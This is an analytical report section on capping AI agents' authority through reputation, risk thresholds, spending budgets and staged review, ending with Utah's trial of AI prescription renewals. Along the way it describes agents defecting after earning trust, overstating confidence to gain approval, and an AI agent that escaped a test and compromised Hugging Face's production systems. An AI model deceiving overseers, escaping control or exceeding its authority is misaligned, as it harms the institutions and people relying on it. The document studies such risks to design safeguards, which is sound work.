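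Those future earnings are a form of continuation value, so the proposal relies on V to make agents behave. But the caps depend on how much trust an agent has earned, not on whether its future earnings exceed what it could gain by defecting. A market could therefore remove the caps from its most trusted agents just as their potential gain from defecting overtook their future earnings, as happened to high-volume sellers in the model by Gatta and colleagues. The proposal also doesn't specify who bears the loss of reputation, which would deter nobody if an operator could easily abandon the agent's name.

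Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Among other remedies, they suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills, each issued by someone who can vouch for that skill. This would stop an agent from using a record in translation to win legal work, but the agent could still be honest on small legal tasks and then defect on a large one.

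Their rules for demotion are stricter than those of most employers. If an agent's reputation falls suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system immediately withdraws the agent's permissions and those of any agents working under it. This reduces open exposure, because the agent can't go on defecting while someone decides what to do. It doesn't help with judgments that nobody checks, because a bad one would neither lower the agent's reputation nor alert the monitor.

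For such judgments, Tomašev and colleagues propose a more drastic rule, which is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a task is too subjective or too costly to check, the delegator should keep splitting it until every part can be checked. The grant agency could do this for some of its work, such as confirming that a budget adds up or that a cited paper exists. But nobody can check at the time whether an idea is promising, and splitting that judgment into parts doesn't make it checkable. If the agency followed the rule literally, it couldn't delegate the most valuable part of grant review to AI systems.

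They acknowledge that checking can cost more than it is worth. For high-consequence tasks, close monitoring may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. For short and unimportant tasks, they suggest skipping the elaborate procedure. That makes sense for each task separately, but many exempt tasks could together carry a lot of risk.

### Limits that depend on risk

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose "delegation envelopes", sets of actions that an institution authorises in advance. In their example, an AI agent has to rebook an employee's trip. If the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher, the agent may act alone, but only to hold the fare and draft a message, not to buy the ticket.

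The more severe an action's consequences, the more certain the system has to be that it is acting properly. It has to estimate the probability that it has understood the request, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. It may act alone only if that probability reaches a threshold, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb do not specify the threshold. An institution that wanted to limit the expected loss from each action to 100 could require 90 percent confidence for an action that might cost 1,000 and 99.9 percent for one that might cost 100,000.

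This limit depends only on risk, so it would be the same for an operator with a large contract to protect and for one about to close down. It protects the institution from an agent that is unsure what it may do, but not from one that overstates its confidence to win approval.

Armesto and Kolb also show that a series of permitted actions can be unacceptable as a whole. A company may let one person draft some payments and approve others, but not draft and approve the same payment. Their framework therefore needs extra rules for sequences, including limits on cumulative risk. Without them, a $200 limit on each fare would allow 1,000 rebookings to cost $200,000.

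Small decisions can also add up to power that no spending limit would catch. DeBardeleben notes that an AI system's authority can broaden in small steps that each look reasonable, while people gradually lose the ability to see what it is doing. He recommends regular audits of the whole sequence of steps to check whether the system's reach is growing and whether people could still reconstruct and undo its work.

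He also describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. A cap on the value of each action might have made little difference, because the damage came from the actions combined. The grant agency faces a slower version of the same problem if hundreds of small awards make one laboratory dominant in its field. The agency could limit the share of awards that go to any one group, and forbid the system to choose its own auditors or edit the scoring rules.

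Shajari proposes reducing an agent's authority when the reasons for trusting it weaken. A principal sets the most that the agent may ever do, and the system permits only as much of this as current evidence supports. Suppose someone has tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If prices become volatile, the tests no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might then limit the agent to smaller trades, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, up to the principal's maximum.

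The system also numbers each change in authority. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and version 42 then lowers its trading limit, the system rejects the order when it comes up for execution. Without this step, decisions made under the old limit could still take effect after the principal had lowered it. Shajari's tests with a simulated broker showed that the software could apply these rules, but not that the rules would prevent harm.

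This limit depends on evidence and risk, but not on V. A principal could use the same system to set a stake cap by adding the operator's remaining contract to the conditions the system tracks. The system would then lower the cap when the operator learned that its contract would not continue.

### Budgets and collateral for agents that spend money

Spending limits are the simplest way to control AI agents that buy things or trade. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose an identity system for such agents. They treat spending beyond an assigned budget as a security threat, in the same category as using a permission the owner never granted. Each delegation in their system also expires at a set time. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) require an agent that passes work to another to give it narrower authority than its own, so a chain of agents can't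 widen the original limit.

A monthly budget of 500 limits losses to that amount, whatever the agent's motives are. But all of an owner's agents have to share the same budget. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy a model at almost no cost, and 100 copies with separate budgets could spend 50,000 a month.

Their system would also attach collateral to an agent's actions in advance. This bond deters the person who put up the money. Like the operator's contract, it deters the model only if the model cares about that person's losses.

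### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged limit with real patients. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow this. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

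The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

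The stakes therefore stay the same throughout, and only the checking declines. This would be a strange design if the main worry were that Doctronic might cheat, because going from full review to 5 percent would cut p, and with it the stake cap, to a twentieth. The design makes more sense as a test of ability, because a system that makes mistakes can't postpone them until the doctors check less often. But 1,250 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes reliably. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 has a 29 percent chance of not occurring among them.

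The limit depends on risk. Doctronic has a continuation value because the state can end the agreement at any time, but the agreement doesn't use it to decide how many renewals to check. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the trial. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, and said the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

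About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found potential weaknesses that people could exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, all in the trial's first phase. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in moving to the next phase. The state has since begun an independent review.

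If those rates held in the last phase, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals, and doctors reviewing all of them would disagree with about 65. If they reviewed only 5 percent, they would see about three of those 65. Missing the rest may be acceptable if the disagreements are minor, and Doctronic's early reports rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". A fixed sample of 5 to 10 percent would be harder to defend if later disagreements were more serious.

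Keeping full review also means the system can do little to relieve Utah's shortage of primary care doctors, because a doctor has to approve every renewal. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage in at least some areas.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Doctronic's first year ended that month, and its agreement allows one extension of up to a year. With several companies involved, the state has to consider their combined risk. If their systems rely on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, and a sample that is large enough for each company separately could still leave the state with more open exposure than it intended.
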